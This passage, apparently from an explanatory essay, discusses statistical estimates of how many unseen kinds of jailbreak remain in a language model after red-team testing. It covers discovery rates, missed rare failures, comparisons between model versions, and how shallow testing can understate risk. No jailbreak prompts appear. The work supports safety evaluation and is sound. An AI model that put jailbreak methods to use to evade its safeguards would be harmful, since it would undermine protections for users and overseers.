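| All unseen and barely seen kinds equally likely | about 30 |
| Even on a logarithmic scale | about 250 |
| Rank law with $a=2$ | about 14,000 |

The team can't distinguish between the last two patterns from these counts. With 22 singletons, an even spread should give 11 doubletons on average, and the rank law should give 5.5. The team saw 8, which either pattern could easily produce.

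The discovery probability is much more reliable at larger scales. If the developer changes nothing, 0.22% of future attempts should succeed with a kind of jailbreak that the red team hadn't seen, however many attempts there are. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 is an attempt like the team's. A billion prompts would then contain 100,000 attempts, and about 220 of them should succeed with an unseen kind. Fixing every jailbreak the team found wouldn't prevent those 220 successes unless the fixes also stopped other kinds.

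Testing can easily miss a particular rare failure. Kaur calculates that 10,000 tests have a 90.5% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tries. A billion similar prompts would trigger it about 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues can forecast how risky the worst of many queries will be, but only for a behavior they have chosen in advance, so their forecasts don't cover a kind of jailbreak nobody has thought of.

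### Are the estimates worth using?

These estimates are most useful for managing a red team. If finding one new kind of jailbreak takes about 450 attempts, a laboratory can compare that effort with what other ways of making the model safer would require. The rate is also a better basis for deciding whether to continue than the number of days since the last find. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses Good-Turing to estimate how likely each of several searchers is to find something new, and chooses between them on that basis. If a second team had 9 singletons after 2,000 attempts, its discovery probability would be 0.45%, twice that of the team in the example, and the next attempts should go to the second team.

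Comparisons between versions of a model are useful for the same reason. When the same team tests both versions with the same judge and the same rule for sorting, some of the errors affect both results alike. Other errors don't cancel, because an attack may suit one version better than the other. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates are invalid because they compare unlike things or measure them badly. Such flaws in the data would also limit the reliability of any estimate based on them.

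A minimum is also useful when a developer has fixed every known jailbreak and claims that the model is secure. An estimate of at least 30 unseen kinds would contradict that claim, and the record suggests that some jailbreaks usually do remain. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported for the UK AI Security Institute that every leading model the institute had tested could be jailbroken. Davies measured progress by the time a jailbreak took, which for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. That measure doesn't require counting kinds of jailbreak but, like a count, it depends on who is attacking.

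People may mistake the minimum for an estimate of the total. In the example with two teams, a report could truthfully say that the teams had found 42 of an estimated 60 kinds of jailbreak, or 70%. If the model really had 140 kinds, they had found only 30%. The number also doesn't measure harm. One unseen kind that extracts instructions for a biological weapon matters more than 29 that produce insults.

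A worse problem is that poor testing makes the result look better. A team that repeats a handful of familiar tricks 10,000 times will have no singletons, so its estimated chance of finding something new is zero. A developer that wanted a low figure could get one without falsifying any data, by hiring such a team or by grouping the jailbreaks found into broad categories. The estimates are therefore useful to a laboratory that wants to find more jailbreaks, but they are weak evidence when a laboratory offers them to get permission to release a model. A regulator given such a figure should ask how many planted flaws the same team caught and who chose those flaws.
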